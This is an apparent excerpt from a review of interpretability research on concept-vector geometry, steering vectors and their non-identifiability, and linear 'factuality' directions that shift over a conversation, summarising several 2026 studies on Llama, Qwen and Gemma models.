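Kozlowski and Boutyline think similar directions are useful because they let a model generalise from one concept to a related one, but Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, treat them as a source of error. When two features are active at once and their directions have a cosine of .6, a later layer that measures the first feature with a dot product also picks up .6 of the second. Lu and colleagues therefore predicted that models would fail more often when a task combines concepts with similar directions.

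Their interference score for a set S of concept vectors is

max over i of (1/|S|) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over j ≠ i.

The score is based on the concept that overlaps most with the others. Researchers add up each concept's absolute cosines with the other concepts, then divide the largest sum by the number of concepts. For three concepts with pairwise absolute cosines of .6, .3 and .1, the largest sum is .6 + .3 = .9, so the score is .9 / 3 = .3. For two concepts, the score is half their absolute cosine. Researchers can compute the score without running the model on the combined task.

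Lu and colleagues first trained small networks on SCAN, an artificial language with commands such as "jump twice". In the 13 settings where accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, more interference went with fewer correct answers (correlations between −.04 and −.28). Longer commands are harder and contain more concepts, so the researchers also compared commands with the same number of concepts. The relationship generally remained, although it was weaker for commands with only two concepts.

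Because they had the complete training data, they could compare the interference score with how often the concepts occurred and how often they occurred together. Interference predicted errors better than either count in 11 of the 13 settings. They also trained networks on identical data with different random seeds, and kept 75 that still made enough errors to study. For each network, they ranked the commands by interference in its own vectors and in those of the other 74, then compared how well the 75 rankings predicted its errors. On average, a network's own ranking came 42nd from the bottom, where chance would give 38th (p = .008), so it beat another network's ranking only about 55% of the time. An individual network's geometry therefore contains some extra information about its errors, but most of what the angles predict seems to be common to networks trained on the same data.

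For larger models, they used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only those for which the model could answer each step separately, so that errors would come from combining the steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −.21. They also tested factual questions in ten languages, using the overlap between a fact's vector in English and the directions typical of the other language. The correlations ranged from −.08 for Chinese to −.29 for Dutch.

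The result for two-step questions depends on centring. Hidden states clustered by type of prompt, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before computing the angles. Without this step the correlation was +.18, so similar directions seemed to help. They had a good reason to centre, because within individual pairs of clusters, interference went with more errors even without centring. Pooling the clusters hid this because the clusters differed in both typical cosine and difficulty. But Lu and colleagues identified the clusters by looking at plots, and another researcher might have drawn them differently.

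The study did not control for frequency in the larger models. Obscure facts might have less distinctive vectors and also be harder to combine, which would produce the same correlation. The study also predicts errors without changing anything inside the model. Researchers could intervene by turning one concept's vector away from the other's, keeping its length the same, and checking whether the model makes fewer errors.

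### Similar steering from different directions

A steering vector can work well even if its angles to other vectors are meaningless. Suppose hidden states have two entries and the output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 5) then has exactly the same effect on the output as adding (1, −5), although their cosine is −0.92 and someone looking only at the geometry would take them for opposites.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument in general form in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to the hidden state changes the output by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect in this approximation, and a steering result can't show which of the two the model uses. The argument is strongest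 for a single prompt, because J differs between prompts and a v₀ that has no effect on one may have an effect on another.

They also tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector made little difference, about .12 to .13 standard deviations on average. The random vectors had length 1, so this test is weak if the steering vector is much longer. With a steering vector of length 10, for example, the combined vector would still have a cosine of .995 with the original. In a second test, they compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same hidden states. The two had cosines between −.54 and .32, but their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that barely affect the output would also look equivalent, so each needs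 to be compared with no steering too.

Braun and colleagues made that comparison by computing differences of means for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using seven prompt formats that varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines of .07 to .86, yet every format shifted answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. Sampling error can't explain the differences in direction between formats, because vectors from different large samples in the same format had cosines above .99.

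The average also included many failures. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. It worked better when the differences for individual training examples were closely aligned with their average. Each example contributes to that average, but with 250 examples this accounts for a cosine of only about .06. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested similar measures of alignment and separation in an artificial setting where the true feature vector was known. These measures were strongly related to how close the recovered direction was to the true one.

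The largest comparison of steering with geometry uses Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, far apart. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 20 values by seven methods. They centred the vectors and compared the cosines between them with those between points spaced 18 degrees apart on a circle. They measured steering by how much more often the model chose the answer that matched the value.

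The first four methods in the table compute a direction from the hidden states for contrasting answers, while the last three derive it from a training objective that rewards the desired output. "Match" is the rank correlation between the vectors' cosines and the theory's, and "gain" is in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B match | Qwen gain | Llama-3.1-8B match | Llama gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
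| Difference of means | .46 | 11.7 | .50 | 17.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | .51 | 10.0 | .42 | 19.9 |
| Rotation towards the difference of means | .40 | 9.4 | .49 | 17.6 |
| Curved path through hidden states | .27 | 9.7 | .31 | 6.6 |
| Gradient descent on the answer | .11 | 9.6 | −.05 | 6.0 |
| Optimised on preferred answers | .12 | 8.9 | .11 | 6.3 |
| Approximate training step | .03 | 5.5 | −.04 | 7.5 |

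In Qwen, the rotation method and gradient descent steered almost equally well, but only the rotation method's vectors substantially matched the theory. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that optimisation can produce any direction that changes the answer, whether or not it corresponds to how the model represents the value. Their summary that the first four methods and the optimised ones steer comparably fits Qwen better than Llama, where three of the first four gained more than twice as much as any optimised method. But in Llama too, the curved-path method and gradient descent had similar gains, although their matches to the theory were .31 and −.05.

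Despite the low matches, the optimised vectors may still contain information about the relations among values. In the two-entry example, the large second entry determines the angle but has no effect on the output. An optimised vector might likewise have a small useful part with the right relations and a large part that obscures them. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore also steered towards one value and measured the model's answers on the other 19. They subtracted averages so that a generally strong vector or an easily influenced value couldn't produce the pattern by itself. With the first four methods, steering more consistently helped compatible values and weakened conflicting ones, while the optimised methods showed almost no such pattern.

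Across the 14 combinations of method and model, this pattern correlated at .84 with the geometric match and at .78 with the steering gain. Fourteen cases are too few to say that geometry is the better predictor. The match with the theory may also be confounded, because one argument in the dataset can express several values. If arguments about achievement are often about power as well, the same texts help define both vectors. In a new sample where about half the arguments had only one value, the match for the difference of means fell from .46 to .32 in Qwen and from .50 to .43 in Llama. It was still well above the match for the optimised methods, so shared texts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

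### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction can also have different effects at different points in one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and trained a linear probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe worked on new questions, but its results reversed when they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave examples of false answers. The probe might therefore have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They added opposite-day prompts to the training data so that the direction would follow the facts in both cases.

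The improved direction still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue made spiritual claims about chakras and ended with the model describing itself as a god. Afterwards, false answers about chakras lay closer to the "factual" end than true ones, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the answers' positions along the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and the 4B version of the model hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing.

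They then steered the model just before it answered, using a separate direction that distinguished questions whose answer was yes from those whose answer was no. With no earlier conversation, steering made the model say yes to chakra questions more often. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it say no more often. In the consciousness conversation, the effect stayed the same throughout. So a successful result in one long conversation may not hold in another. This experiment doesn't test the factuality direction itself, which came from hidden states at the answer, not before it.

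### What a successful intervention leaves open

A steering result that passes the controls shows that the direction affects the output, at least for the prompts and strengths tested, but not that researchers have named the direction correctly. Gemma's factuality direction could have a more stable meaning under another name, such as "what the current character would assert". To choose between two names, researchers need a case where the names would lead us to expect different results, such as opposite day, when the true answer differs from the expected one. The direction passed that test after retraining but failed the next one. An emotion vector that changes a model's choices needs the same kind of test before researchers can rely on its label.

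Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction's neighbours are meaningful, since (1, 5) and (1, −5) both steer well. To test whether the model uses an angle, researchers have to change it. They could remove the soft–hard component from the beautiful–ugly axis, then steer "piano" with the rest. If the model still called the piano more beautiful but no longer softer, the angle between the two axes would explain the spillover. If it still called the piano softer, something else would have to explain the spillover.
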